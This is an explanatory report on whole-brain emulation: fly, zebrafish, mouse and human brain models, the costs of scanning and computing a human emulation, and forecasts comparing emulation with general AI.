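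Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, started from a connectome of the adult brain with more than 50 million synapses. They modelled 127,400 neurons as identical point neurons. Other researchers had used software to predict which chemical each neuron releases, and this determined whether its synapses were excitatory or inhibitory. The voltage of neuron i follows the leaky integrate-and-fire equation, with a time constant of 20 milliseconds. In place of R·I(t) it has gᵢ, the drive from incoming spikes, which fades according to a second equation:

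dgᵢ/dt = −gᵢ/τ

Here τ is 5 milliseconds. Whenever neuron j fires, gᵢ rises by 0.275 millivolts for each synapse from j to i if j is excitatory, and falls by the same amount if j is inhibitory. The neuron fires when its voltage is 7 millivolts above rest. One spike through one excitatory synapse raises a resting neuron's voltage by at most about 0.04 millivolts, so a single spike would have to arrive through about 160 synapses to make the neuron fire.

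Shiu and colleagues fitted only one value, the 0.275 millivolts, and took the others from earlier studies. They chose 0.275 millivolts so that stimulating the sugar-sensing neurons 100 times a second would make MN9, a motor neuron that helps extend the proboscis (the fly's feeding tube), fire at about 80% of its maximum rate. The result depended on the wiring. With the correct wiring, stimulating the sugar-sensing neurons activated MN9 in every run, but when they shuffled the connection strengths at random, it did so in only one run in 100.

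Earlier experiments had identified ten types of neuron that respond to sugar and can trigger feeding movements. The model correctly predicted that all ten respond to sugar and that eight of them can activate MN9. It was less good at predicting which neurons are necessary, identifying three of the five types that flies need to start feeding on sugar.

Some of the predictions were new. An earlier study had suggested that neurons labelled Ir94e, which respond to low levels of salt, attract flies to it. The model predicted that these neurons would inhibit feeding, though not enough to stop a fly responding to very strong sugar, and experiments confirmed both parts. A prediction about antennal grooming, which played no part in the fitting, was perhaps more impressive. Two groups of touch-sensitive neurons connect directly to a cell called aBN1, one through 103 synapses and the other through 78.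 The model predicted that only the first group would strongly activate aBN1, and recordings from flies confirmed this. The synapse counts alone would suggest that both groups activate it, but in the model the second group also excites three inhibitory neurons that suppress aBN1. Nobody has yet tested this explanation in a fly.

Futurism reported that the model predicted motor behaviour with 95% accuracy. The paper's overall figure is 91%, for 164 predictions that Shiu and colleagues could check. The 95% may come from one part of the work, in which they used light to activate 106 types of neuron in real flies and watched whether the proboscis moved. The model was right about 101 types, or 95%. But only 14 types produced any movement, so someone who guessed "no movement" every time would have scored 87%. It is fairer to say that the model identified 10 of those 14 types and wrongly predicted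 movement for one other. Its accuracy on the remaining predictions in the paper was 84%.

Some of the model's errors have a likely cause. Every neuron in the model is silent until something stimulates it, whereas many real neurons fire all the time. Activating a cell type called Phantom makes a real fly extend its proboscis. Phantom is probably inhibitory, and Shiu and colleagues suggest that it silences another inhibitory neuron that otherwise holds back the feeding circuit. This cannot happen in the model, where the second neuron is already silent. The model also missed the role of a cell type called Usnea. When Shiu and colleagues disabled a gene that Usnea needs to process neuropeptides, flies behaved as if the whole cell type had been silenced, so Usnea probably relies on neuropeptides, which the model omits.

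Shiu and colleagues don't expect the model's firing rates to be exact, and they warn that it may get precise timing wrong. It has no plasticity, so it cannot learn. They tested it on two short pathways from sensation to movement, which provides little evidence of how well it would handle courtship, navigation or memory.

### Giving the fly a body

Other groups have built virtual flies that move well without a simulated brain. NeuroMechFly has 65 body segments and can walk, groom and follow a scent while avoiding obstacles. Its developers have also used the visual-system model of Lappalainen and colleagues to help it follow another virtual fly. In 2025, Vaxenburg and colleagues published a virtual fly that walks and flies under the control of an artificial neural network trained on the movements of real flies.

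In March 2026 the start-up Eon Systems, where Shiu is a senior scientist, showed a video of a virtual fly that walks, grooms and drinks. The company had connected the 2024 brain model to NeuroMechFly's body. Its co-founder Alex Wissner-Gross called the result the first embodiment of a whole-brain emulation to produce multiple behaviours, and said viewers were seeing "a copy of a biological brain", Futurism reported.

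There are good reasons to doubt that description. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* pointed out that Eon had published code for the existing brain model but not for the new part, the connection between brain and body. The 2024 brain model does not include the ventral nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, which carries motor signals to the body. Something else therefore had to turn the model's output into leg movements, and NeuroMechFly comes with its own controllers for walking and grooming. Without the missing code, outsiders cannot tell whether Eon relied on controllers of that kind, in which case the brain model may only have selected which behaviour to perform.

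It is also doubtful whether the 2024 model is an emulation. It has point neurons, fixed synapses and no proper neuromodulation, so it doesn't meet the minimum criteria that Zanichelli and colleagues, including Shiu himself, set for one. Predicting so much from the wiring is still an achievement.

A map published on 3 September 2026 removes one of these obstacles. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* announced a complete connectome of a male fly's brain and nerve cord, made with the Janelia research campus in Virginia. The map contains about 166,700 neurons, and Google Research calls it the largest brain map to date. Because both parts come from the same animal, a modeller can now follow a signal from the eyes or antennae through the brain and nerve cord towards the muscles.

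Within days, people were posting videos in which the fly connectome appeared to play Doom, Minecraft and the rhythm game Beat Saber. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, Mineault (2026) examined the demonstrations whose source he could find and concluded that most lack a full loop from sensing to action. The creator of the Beat Saber demonstration acknowledged that it was overtrained on one music track and didn't work on others. It made little use of what was on the screen, and a program can do well on one track by memorising when to move. Other projects trained a flexible program to translate the connectome's activity into game moves, or changed the connectome's own connections through training. In such cases, the skill may come almost entirely from the training.

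A simple way to check how much a connectome contributes is to repeat the demonstration with shuffled wiring, as Shiu and colleagues did. If a shuffled network plays just as well after the same training, the fly's wiring does not explain the performance. Cutting off the visual input would show whether the program is responding to the game. Mineault welcomes the public interest but says getting an intact connectome to run the whole loop is still a research problem.

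### The zebrafish larva

Researchers have made more progress in recording the larval zebrafish brain than in mapping it. The brain is transparent and has about 100,000 neurons, so they can record the activity of around 80% of them at once, though only about once a second. They have imaged whole brains in enough detail to see synapses, but people are still correcting the software's tracing of the neurons.

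ZAPBench, a public benchmark, tests how well programs can forecast the activity of about 70,000 neurons in one fish. Immer and colleagues trained a network on the recordings as raw video. It did best when given only a short stretch of past activity, and did worse the further ahead it had to predict. Training it on two other fish first didn't help. The researchers expect to map the wiring of the same fish, which would let them test directly how much a connectome improves the forecasts.

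simZFish, a model published in 2024, reproduces one behaviour, in which a fish swims to stay in place when its surroundings appear to drift. Its units represent groups of neurons, and the modellers based their properties on recordings from 12 fish and behavioural tests on 38. They also built a robot that used the same controller to hold its position in moving water. This shows that the proposed circuit is sufficient for the behaviour outside a computer, but simZFish models one reflex and not the fish's brain.

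### The mouse

A mouse has about 70 million neurons, and nobody has mapped more than a small fraction of their connections. The best map comes from MICrONS, a consortium that received funding from the American intelligence agencies' research arm. Its researchers recorded about 75,000 neurons in the visual cortex of a mouse over six days. They then sliced and imaged a cubic millimetre of the same tissue, which contains about 120,000 neurons and in which software detected 523 million synapses. By January 2025, people had checked and corrected the long output fibres of only about 1,700 neurons. The data are valuable because they show both the activity and the wiring of the same cells, but the map is not yet a working model.

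Wang and colleagues (2025) built the predictive model that accompanied this work without using the wiring. They trained an artificial neural network on 900 minutes of recordings from about 67,000 neurons in the visual cortex as mice watched natural films. One part of the network uses the film and the position of the pupil to work out what reaches the retina, and another takes account of behaviour such as running speed. A shared core processes this information, and a final part turns the result into a prediction of each neuron's activity.

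The model predicted responses to new kinds of visual stimulus, and its simulated neurons responded most strongly to the same orientations and positions as the real ones. Wang and colleagues also found that training the core once, on eight mice, and adapting only the outer parts to a new animal worked better than training a separate network for each mouse. But the units inside the core do not correspond to cells in the mouse, so the model cannot show what cutting a particular connection would do. In the terms of this debate, it is a good simulation of how part of the visual cortex responds.

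In 2020, Billeh and colleagues at the Allen Institute in Seattle modelled a column of mouse visual cortex with about 52,000 compartment-model neurons, surrounded by 179,000 point neurons. They estimated the connections from many separate experiments and adjusted them until the firing resembled recordings. Independent experiments later confirmed some of the predictions about the circuit's organisation that came from the model. But another group found that although the model's firing rates were roughly right, the flow of current through the layers of the cortex did not match recordings. They improved the model by changing the connection weights and adding feedback from other areas.

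In 2025 the institute also took part in a much larger simulation on Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer. It covered the whole mouse cortex, with about 9 million compartment-model neurons and 26 billion synapses. Nobody has a synapse-level map of a whole mouse cortex, so the modellers had to generate the wiring from statistics. The simulation showed that a computer can handle detailed neurons on this scale, but it did not produce a mouse's behaviour. Schons reports that no simulated rodent brain yet controls a simulated body.

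Eon nevertheless plans to emulate a mouse brain within two years. Wissner-Gross argues that, after the fly, the mouse is a question "of scale, not of kind". But the fly model began with a finished connectome, while researchers have mapped only about 0.2% of the mouse brain by volume.

### The promise of a simulated human brain

Forecasts of when a human brain will be simulated have a poor record. In 2009 Henry Markram, the neuroscientist who led the Blue Brain Project in Switzerland, told the TEDGlobal conference that a human brain could be built within ten years. Blue Brain had started in 2005 to simulate part of a rodent's brain in great detail. In 2013 the European Union launched the Human Brain Project, which had related goals and a budget of roughly €1 billion over a decade. Neither project had produced a simulated human brain by 2023, when the Human Brain Project ended.

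In 2024, Blue Brain's researchers published a model of 36 cubic millimetres of rat cortex. It has 4.2 million neurons, about one for every 20,000 in the human brain, and 14.2 billion synapses. The researchers placed cells of 60 shapes at densities that matched experimental data, and fitted the ion channels to recordings from slices of tissue. They had no map of the wiring, so they put synapses where branches of different neurons came close together, then removed many of them to match the number measured in real tissue.

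The finished model reproduced the cortex's spontaneous activity and its response to a moving whisker, down to the millisecond. It also reproduced the effect of silencing selected neurons with light. These are better tests than many larger simulations have passed. However, Zanichelli and colleagues note that the whisker data came mainly from a different part of the cortex from the one the model represents. The neuroscientist Yves Frégnac has criticised the method for producing wiring that is only statistically realistic. Neighbouring neurons in a real brain may not connect, for reasons that can't be inferred from their proximity, so a model with the right average number of synapses could still compute the wrong thing.

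Blue Brain's work had some value, since its methods have influenced later models of the mouse brain. But the ten-year promise assumed that researchers could infer most of the missing biology from general rules, and no one has yet shown that those rules are good enough for a whole rat brain.

Other groups have since reached human scale by using much simpler neurons. In 2021 Yamaura, Yamazaki and colleagues simulated a human-sized cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain that helps control movement, with 68 billion point neurons and 5.4 trillion synapses. They took the density of cells and the typical reach of connections from anatomical studies. To test the model, they simulated a reflex that keeps the eyes on a moving scene. One type of cell fired 50 to 80 times a second, within the range of 20 to 100 reported in studies of various animals. Many incorrect models would also produce rates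 within such a wide range. The simulation ran 578 times slower than real time.

Lu and colleagues went further with their Digital Twin Brain, which has 86 billion point neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses and runs on about 14,000 graphics processors. They used brain scans to estimate how many neurons each region contains and how strongly the regions connect. They then tuned the model to match functional MRI recordings, which measure changes in blood flow, from a person looking at and rating images. Across the cortex, the model's signal correlated with the person's at 0.75. After further training to predict people's emotional ratings of the images, the model's output correlated with the real ratings at 0.66.

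Each measurement in such a scan averages over hundreds of thousands of neurons, so even a perfect match would be weak evidence that the simulated cells behave like real ones. The model also gives a typical neuron in the cortex about 1,000 synapses, while estimates for the human cortex imply roughly 10,000. The model's connections within and between regions are statistical, so it contains nobody's memories, and it cannot talk or plan.

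### Why neuron count does not measure fidelity

The number of neurons in a simulation mainly reflects the size of the computer. Anyone with enough computer memory can create 86 billion point neurons, as many as in a human brain, and connect them at random, but the resulting network would have none of a human being's abilities.

A model's neuron count also reveals little about which parts of the brain it covers. The human cerebellum contains about 69 billion of the brain's 86 billion neurons in a tenth of its volume. Yamaura and colleagues' cerebellar model therefore has nearly 80% as many neurons as a human brain, yet it leaves out the entire cerebral cortex, on which language and reasoning depend.

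The source of a model's connections is more important than its size. Each connection in the fly model corresponds to one that software and human proofreaders traced in a real fly, and the modellers fitted only one number. None of the 47.8 trillion synapses in the Digital Twin Brain corresponds to an observed synapse. The fly model is hundreds of thousands of times smaller, but experimenters can use it to predict what a named neuron does and then check the prediction in a fly.

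More biological detail doesn't guarantee accuracy either. BAAIWorm's neurons are far more realistic than the identical point neurons in the fly model, but the fly model has passed many more tests on living animals. More detail means more values to measure or fit, and where measurements are missing, the model can be wrong in more ways.

Judging fidelity directly means comparing a model's predictions with a real nervous system, preferably in situations the modellers did not use to fit the model. The result also needs a baseline, such as a shuffled network or always guessing "no". Zanichelli and colleagues say the field still lacks standard tests of this kind. When they scored existing models from 0 to 3 on ten aspects, no model did well on all of them.

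The table below uses estimates from Zanichelli and colleagues and from Schons. "Mapped" refers to wiring at the level of single synapses, and "recorded" to the share of neurons recorded at single-cell resolution.

| Species | Neurons | Share mapped | Share recorded | Behaviour reproduced |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 302 | All, in several animals | About 50% | Crawling, and zigzag movement towards a chemical |
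| Zebrafish larva | About 100,000 | Whole brain imaged, tracing unfinished | About 80% | Holding position as the surroundings drift |
| Fruit fly | About 140,000 in the brain, 166,700 with the nerve cord | All | About 1% | Circuit activity that triggers feeding movements and antennal grooming |
| Mouse | About 70 million | About 0.2% | 1–2% | None, though models predict responses in the visual cortex |
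| Human | About 86 billion | About a millionth, mostly without proofreading | Close to 0% | Firing rates during an eye reflex, and a fitted match to image ratings |

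## What would it take to scan and run a human brain, and when could it happen?

One of today's fastest electron microscopes would need about 190,000 years to image every synapse in a human brain. Computing is a smaller obstacle, because a simplified model of the whole brain could probably run in real time on tens of thousands of processors, and AI companies already own clusters of that size. In May 2026 the Allen Institute said human brain emulation was likely a few decades away. Engineers may well build human-level AI by other means before then.

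The scan requires a dead brain, so researchers have to record any activity beforehand. In human patients, a single probe records about 100 neurons at most, typically for 10 to 20 minutes during surgery. Zanichelli and colleagues think it will never be possible to record every neuron in a human brain, because methods that cover the whole brain can't tell neurons apart, and methods that pick out single neurons reach only a few of them. The scan would therefore have to supply nearly all the information specific to one person's brain.

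### Fixing and cutting the tissue

The first step is fixation. In animals, researchers pump chemicals through the brain as the animal dies, to hold the brain's structure in place, and then remove it. Stains and gels soak into tissue slowly, and microscopes accept only small samples, so the next step is to cut the brain up. Pieces about 1 millimetre thick give reliable results, though bigger brains are harder to cut smoothly. An average human brain is about 1,200 cubic centimetres, enough for 1.2 million cubes 1 millimetre across.

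Electron microscopy usually needs much thinner slices, often about 30 nanometres (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre). One human brain cut that thinly would cover 40,000 square metres, more than five football pitches. If a slice tears or goes missing, every fibre that passed through it has a gap.

Expansion microscopy avoids such thin slices. LICONN, a version published in 2025, uses a gel that swells in water to stretch tissue about 16-fold in each direction, enough to show details about 20 nanometres across. This increases the volume about 4,100-fold (16³), so one expanded human brain would fill about 5 cubic metres. LICONN also labels proteins that distinguish excitatory synapses from inhibitory ones. Nobody has tried expansion on anything close to a whole human brain, and uneven swelling or differences between batches could make neighbouring pieces hard to match.

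### Imaging

The thinnest axons, the long output fibres of neurons, are about 50 nanometres wide, and the gap between two neurons at a synapse is 20 to 30 nanometres. To see both clearly, researchers want voxels (the three-dimensional equivalent of pixels) 10 to 20 nanometres wide. A scan of a whole human brain at 10 nanometres would contain 1.2 × 10²¹ voxels.

The fastest electron microscopes use 91 beams at once and can read 3.6 billion voxels a second in short bursts. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that downtime and sample changes reduce this to between 100 and 200 million on average. At the higher rate, a human brain would take one microscope

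1.2 × 10²¹ ÷ (2 × 10⁸) = 6 × 10¹² seconds ≈ 190,000 years

At the lower rate, it would take 380,000 years. A published estimate falls between the two, at about 30,000 microscopes for a decade, or 300,000 microscope-years. At $0.5 million to $10 million each, 30,000 microscopes would cost $15 billion to $300 billion, before maintenance and staff. A mouse brain is about 2,400 times smaller, and 20 microscopes could image one in four years.

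Real projects may be slower than the calculation above assumes. One American team plans to image up to 10 cubic millimetres of mouse brain in five years with two 91-beam microscopes. That is about 1 cubic millimetre per microscope per year, while the assumed rate is about 6. The team will spend some of the five years developing its methods, so the gap should narrow in later projects.

The same rough arithmetic gives a wide range of scanning times for expansion microscopy. The LICONN team imaged 0.001 cubic millimetres in 6.5 hours, or about 1.3 cubic millimetres a year, so one microscope would take around 900,000 years to image a human brain. But the team used standard equipment not designed for speed. ExA-SPIM, a faster light microscope, reads voxels about 56 times as quickly. If someone combined that speed with LICONN's resolution, a human brain would take about 16,000 microscope-years.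 ExA-SPIM systems cost $175,000 to $250,000 each, so enough of them to finish in a year would cost roughly $3 billion to $4 billion. No such machine exists yet, and each extra round of staining and imaging to reveal more proteins would add to the time.

Scanning a human brain would be much easier if the images didn't have to show synapses. SYNAPSE, a group of laboratories in Asia and Australia, has reached an X-ray imaging speed of 1 cubic millimetre a minute. At that rate, imaging a human brain would take a little over two years. Its voxels are 300 nanometres across, so the images will show cells and long fibres but not individual synapses.

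The largest sample of human brain imaged at synaptic detail is about 1 cubic millimetre and was removed during surgery for epilepsy. The report by Zanichelli and colleagues gives its share of the brain as 0.00007% in one place and 0.000001% in another. For a brain of 1.2 million cubic millimetres, the share is about 0.00008%, so the first figure is about right and the second is about 80 times too small.

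### Tracing and proofreading

Software then aligns the images and works out which voxels belong to the same neuron. Even very rare mistakes matter, because a millimetre of axon crosses 50,000 images if they are 20 nanometres apart. If the software had a 1 in 100,000 chance of losing the axon at each image, it would follow the axon correctly for a millimetre about 61% of the time, and for a centimetre less than 1% of the time. Some human axons are much longer than that, running from the cortex to the lower spine.

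The software can break one neuron into pieces or join two neurons together, and proofreaders have to find and correct both kinds of mistake. The local part of one mouse cortical neuron's axon takes about 40 hours to correct. In the human sample, experts spent more than 3.5 hours on each neuron, and the original release included only 104 proofread cells out of about 16,000. At 3.5 hours each, the brain's 86 billion neurons would take about 300 billion hours, or 150 million people working for a year. This is probably too low, because most of the axons in the sample left it after a short distance.

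AI is reducing this work quickly. PATHFINDER, a system that proposes ways to join fragments and then judges whether the result looks like a real neuron, reportedly increased proofreading speed 84-fold on high-quality images. If that held for a whole human brain, proofreading would take 1.8 million person-years by the same calculation. That is still far too much for people to do, so a human connectome depends on software whose output needs almost no correction.

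Another approach makes neurons easier to tell apart. PRISM, from the non-profit research organisation E11 Bio, uses viruses to make each neuron produce a random combination of 18 proteins, which acts as a barcode. If a fibre disappears and reappears some distance away, software can match the two pieces by their barcodes. In mouse tissue, this made automatic tracing eight times more accurate. The 18 proteins, each present or absent, give about 262,000 combinations. In a human brain, more than 300,000 neurons would share each barcode, so the software would also have to use their positions. Because neurons have to make the proteins while they are alive, a human donor would need engineered viruses throughout the brain before death. A current virus given through the bloodstream reaches only 5 to 20% of cells.

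### Cost per neuron and storage

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that mapping a neuron, from preparing the tissue to proofreading, cost about $16,500 for the original worm connectome and about $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae, in 2025 prices. At $100 per neuron, mapping a mouse brain would cost $7 billion and a human brain $8.6 trillion. For a human connectome to cost $10 billion, the price would have to fall to about 12 cents per neuron.

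Extrapolating from the zebrafish price per neuron also underestimates the cost of imaging a human brain, because imaging costs depend on volume. A zebrafish larva packs about 100,000 neurons into 0.08 cubic millimetres. Each human neuron, with its share of the surrounding tissue, takes up about 17 times as much space.

Storage is expensive but looks manageable. At two bytes per voxel, images of a mouse brain would take up about 1 exabyte (10¹⁸ bytes) and those of a human brain 2 to 2.8 zettabytes (10²¹ bytes). *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, the online summary of a report by Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), gives half these amounts, which would fit one byte per voxel. By one estimate, the world had about 16 zettabytes of digital storage in 2025, so an uncompressed scan of one human brain could fill an eighth of it. But a recent compression method shrinks such images by up to 128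 times without spoiling the tracing, which would bring a human brain down to about 16 to 22 exabytes, an amount that a few of the largest data centres could hold.

### How much computing would it take?

If the scan succeeded and researchers knew how each type of neuron behaves, the computing needed to run the model would depend on its level of detail. Zanichelli and colleagues worked through an intermediate case, in which each neuron has five compartments with ion channels, and synapses briefly strengthen or weaken with use. This case leaves out long-term plasticity, so the emulation could not form new memories.

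A simple program updates every part of the model 10,000 times a second. A synapse of this kind takes about 8 arithmetic operations per update, or 80,000 FLOP/s, and a neuron takes about 3.45 million FLOP/s. For 170 trillion synapses and 86 billion neurons, the total is

(1.7 × 10¹⁴ × 8 × 10⁴) + (8.6 × 10¹⁰ × 3.45 × 10⁶) ≈ 1.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s

This is close to the 10 exaFLOP/s (10¹⁹ FLOP/s) that Zanichelli and colleagues give in their summary. Synapses account for 98% of it, and estimates of their number in the whole brain range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

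The H100, a processor that many AI companies use, performs about 67 × 10¹² ordinary 32-bit operations a second. Dividing gives

1.4 × 10¹⁹ ÷ (67 × 10¹²) ≈ 200,000 processors

Colossus, a cluster that the AI company xAI built with 100,000 H100s, provides 6.7 exaFLOP/s of ordinary arithmetic, about half of what this program needs. Zanichelli and colleagues consider the program within reach of systems like Colossus, which can in theory exceed 100 exaFLOP/s. But that peak relies on circuits designed to multiply large, regular blocks of numbers, and simulating a brain's scattered connections makes poor use of them.

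### Why memory sets the limit

The main problem is reading memory fast enough, not doing the arithmetic. If a synapse takes 16 bytes to describe, 170 trillion of them take 2.7 petabytes (a petabyte is 10¹⁵ bytes). An H100 has 80 gigabytes of fast memory, so 34,000 of them could hold the synapses. But the program has to read all 2.7 petabytes 10,000 times a second. An H100 can read about 3 terabytes a second, so the program would need about 9 million of them.

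A program can avoid this by updating a synapse only when a spike arrives. At rest, neurons in the human cortex fire about 0.5 to 4 times a second, so nearly all of the 10,000 updates a second change nothing important. When a spike arrives, the program can calculate all of the synapse's drift since the last spike in about 100 operations. The table shows the effect at an average of one spike a second. The figures are rough and assume that processors run at full speed.

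| What the processors have to do | H100s needed, updating everything every 0.1 milliseconds | H100s needed, updating synapses only when spikes arrive |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Arithmetic | 200,000 | 4,700 |
| Reading and writing memory | 9 million | 3,600 |
| Holding the synapses in memory | 34,000 | 34,000 |

In the second version, the limit is how much data the processors can hold. The gap is smaller in practice than in the table, because processors are slow at reading data scattered around their memory. If neurons fired several times a second, reading speed could become the limit again.

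Long-term learning would need more memory, because each synapse would have to keep a record of its recent history. That could double the 16 bytes, though storing some numbers less precisely would offset part of the increase. Holding a total of 3 to 5 petabytes would take 37,500 to 62,500 H100s. To run on only 10,000, the model would have to fit into 0.8 petabytes, probably by dropping most of the weaker synapses. Nobody has shown that a brain model would still work properly after that.

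Faster chips alone won't remove the problem. Over the past two decades, peak processing speed has grown about 3-fold every two years, compared with 1.6-fold for the speed of reading memory and 1.4-fold for the speed of links between chips. Experience also suggests that simulations run well below their theoretical speed. The Digital Twin Brain, with simpler neurons and fewer than a third as many synapses as assumed here, ran 65 to 119 times slower than real time on 14,000 graphics processors.

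All these figures could be far too low if an emulation needs more biological detail. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated in 2008 that emulating a brain would take between 10¹⁵ and 10³⁰ FLOP/s, depending on the level of detail. They put a network of spiking neurons at about 10¹⁸ and a full electrical model at about 10²², so the five-compartment model falls between the two. If an emulation had to represent the proteins inside each cell, no computer today would be nearly powerful enough.

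### Matching a brain's abilities without copying it

In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), a report for the funder Open Philanthropy, Joe Carlsmith estimated how much computing would be enough to do what the brain can do by any method, not only emulation. He thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would be enough with the right software, which he said might be very hard to create.

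One of his methods is to count the signals the brain sends. With 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses that each receive between 0.1 and 1 spikes a second, the brain handles 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals a second. Allowing 1 to 100 operations for each signal gives a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. About 15 H100s can perform 10¹⁵ ordinary operations a second.

Carlsmith's figure is about 14,000 times lower than the estimate for the five-compartment model. The two are compatible because a program that only has to perform as well as a brain can skip internal steps that an emulation must reproduce, including any that make little difference to the result. Carlsmith's estimate is therefore relevant to building AI from scratch, and it suggests that software is more likely than computing power to hold that back, as Allen and Greaves argued.

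### Forecasts

The Allen Institute gives no precise year for a human emulation. It reports that scientists think complete emulations of a zebrafish larva and a fruit fly could take three to eight years. Anton Arkhipov, who works at the institute, co-wrote the 2025 report, so these forecasts come from the same small group of people and are not an independent check on it. Paul Allen, who co-founded the institute, thought in 2011 that 2045 was too early, which is compatible with "a few decades".

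Whether three to eight years is realistic for a fly depends on what counts as an emulation. Zanichelli and colleagues set a lower standard in their online summary than in their full report. The lower standard requires only nearly all the neurons, an accurate connectome, a variety of cell types, neuron models at least as detailed as point neurons, and timing fine enough to capture spikes. The existing fly model meets much of this standard, so a better version could plausibly meet all of it within a few years. The full report's standard requires data on learning and neuromodulation that nobody has for a whole fly.

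Past progress gives another way to judge the human forecast. The largest complete connectome grew from 302 neurons in 1986 to about 140,000 in 2024, doubling about every 4.3 years. At that pace, a mouse connectome would arrive in the early 2060s and a human one shortly after 2100. This is a crude extrapolation from two points, and there are good reasons to expect faster progress, including the falling cost of proofreading. Still, emulating a human brain within a few decades would require mapping to speed up a great deal, and the extrapolation allows no time for turning the map into a working model.

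More funding could speed up progress. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation. They estimate that a comprehensive mouse programme would cost between $100 million and about $1 billion, and expect a successful mouse emulation to lead to large investments in a human one. Mouse emulation is therefore a useful milestone, and if no one has achieved it by the mid-2040s, a human emulation soon afterwards would be very unlikely.

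### Emulation first, or AI first?

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, expected brain emulation to arrive before other forms of human-level AI. In *The Age of Em* (2016), he argued that emulation would probably be possible within about a century, because it needs better scanners, better models of cells and cheaper computers, but no theory of how intelligence works. AI researchers he had asked typically said that their own specialities had moved 5 to 10% of the way to human-level ability in the previous 20 years. At that rate, getting all the way there would take two to four centuries.

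Hanson's estimate for AI depended on those informal answers and on progress staying steady. But trained networks have improved much faster since 2016 than his figures implied, and many forecasters now expect general AI sooner than the few decades that the Allen Institute allows for emulation. Mapping has advanced too, but the largest complete connectome is still that of a fly. AI will therefore probably come first, though the order could reverse if AI progress stalled for decades, or if governments halted it while work on emulation continued.

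Emulation would also be an expensive way to build useful machines. If an H100 rents for $2 an hour, 34,000 of them would cost $68,000 an hour and do roughly one person's work. Better chips and simpler models would reduce this cost, but an AI system that did the same work on a few dozen processors would still be far cheaper. The remaining reasons to emulate a brain would be science, medicine or the wish to reproduce a particular person.

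If AI does come first, it could speed up emulation. AI already does much of the tracing, and more capable systems might eliminate the need for proofreading. The LICONN team trained networks to predict the locations of certain synaptic proteins from the shape of the tissue alone, which could save rounds of staining. AI could also help researchers choose the most informative experiments, write faster simulation software and design better microscopes.

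Other steps would take time however good the software was. One expansion method takes four to five days to take a thin piece of tissue from fixation to finished images, mostly spent waiting for chemical reactions and for gels to set and swell. Someone would have to build thousands of microscopes and handle 1.2 million blocks of tissue. Measuring how synapses change over a month takes a month, unless a simulation can replace the experiment. Researchers would also want to scan and emulate at least one mouse before attempting a person. If they later found they had missed an important molecule, they might be unable to measure it, because scanning would have used up the brain.

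## Does the brain's complexity show that intelligence is hard to engineer?

The brain's complexity is only weak evidence that intelligence is hard to engineer, because evolution would probably have produced a complicated brain even if a much simpler machine could do the same work. To show that human-level AI is far off, a critic has to name something in the brain that such an AI would need and that engineers are unlikely to find soon. Optimists have also argued from biology, citing the small size of the human genome and the amount of computing a brain seems to do. The genome argument proves less than Kurzweil claimed, and AI companies have already passed the best-known computing milestone without settling the question.

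### Birds and aeroplanes

Aeroplane designers took ideas from birds, but aeroplanes have no feathers and do not flap. The 2025 conference paper *When Planes Fly Better than Birds* uses this history to ask whether AI designers should imitate human thinking at all. In *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* (2021), Daniel Kokotajlo uses it to criticise the argument that advanced AI is far off because the brain has some seemingly important property that nobody knows how to give a machine and that evolution took a very long time to produce.

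Kokotajlo imagines a sceptic making the same kind of argument in the late 1800s. The sceptic points out that birds flap, while the flying machines of the day have propellers and fixed wings. Air may also move between a bird's feathers in ways that a diagram of its bones and muscles leaves out, and nobody knows how birds soar for long distances without flapping. These points were reasonable at the time, but aeroplanes arrived soon afterwards. Allen and Greaves were right that a diagram of a bird's anatomy is not enough to simulate its flight, but the Wright brothers didn't need to simulate a bird. Kokotajlo adds that there is still no full theory of flapping flight, so understanding birds has taken longer than building aeroplanes.

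Kokotajlo argues that evolution works under constraints that engineers can escape. Even if a simple network ten times the size of a human brain, trained for ten times as long, would be as intelligent as a person, natural selection would have been unlikely to produce one. A brain that big would need about ten times the energy and would make birth much harder, and a childhood ten times longer would give an animal many more chances to die before it could breed. Instincts and specialised circuits provided the same abilities without such a large brain or long childhood. Evolution could also find them easily, since millions of individuals were competing in each generation anyway. Kokotajlo suggests that much of the brain's machinery may serve to keep people's behaviour directed towards reproduction rather than to make them clever.

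Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence, makes the argument more precise:

odds that AI is hard, after = odds before × P(intricate brain if AI is hard) ÷ P(intricate brain if AI is easy)

Suppose someone starts at even odds and thinks an intricate brain was 99% likely if AI is hard and 95% likely if AI is easy. Learning that the brain is intricate multiplies their odds that AI is hard by 1.04, which raises the probability from 50% to 51%. If they had thought an intricate brain was only 50% likely if AI is easy, the probability would rise to 66%. The disagreement is therefore about how often evolution produces a complicated design when a simple one would do. Kokotajlo thinks it nearly always does, and his reasons are good. But they only show that the brain's intricacy is almost no evidence about whether AI is hard, not that a simple design for intelligence exists.

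### Engine power and the date of flight

Kokotajlo also treats flight as a precedent for a forecasting method. He guessed that the key variable was an engine's power divided by its weight, and that aeroplanes should have appeared soon after engines matched the flight muscles of birds. His research assistant, Amogh Nanjajjar, then collected figures for engines, focusing on the period before 1910. They show that power-to-weight improved over time and that powered flight arrived around the time engines matched bird muscle.

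The Wright brothers' engine of 1903 gives an idea of the numbers. It produced about 12 horsepower, or 9,000 watts, and weighed about 82 kilograms:

9,000 W ÷ 82 kg ≈ 110 W/kg

Estimates for bird flight muscle range from around 100 watts per kilogram in steady flight to a few hundred in short bursts.

Kokotajlo concludes from this that insight and experiment decided who invented the aeroplane, but not in which decade. He acknowledges that he had no figures for many early engines, that the weights of many steam engines include the whole locomotive, and that the figure for birds comes from one species. One critic objected that the forecast was out by a factor of ten, and that it did not count as a forecast because Kokotajlo made it more than a century after the event. Kokotajlo chose power-to-weight as his variable before looking at the engine data, but he already knew roughly when aeroplanes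 had appeared. Someone in 1890 would have had to pick it over other plausible candidates, such as wing shape or steering.

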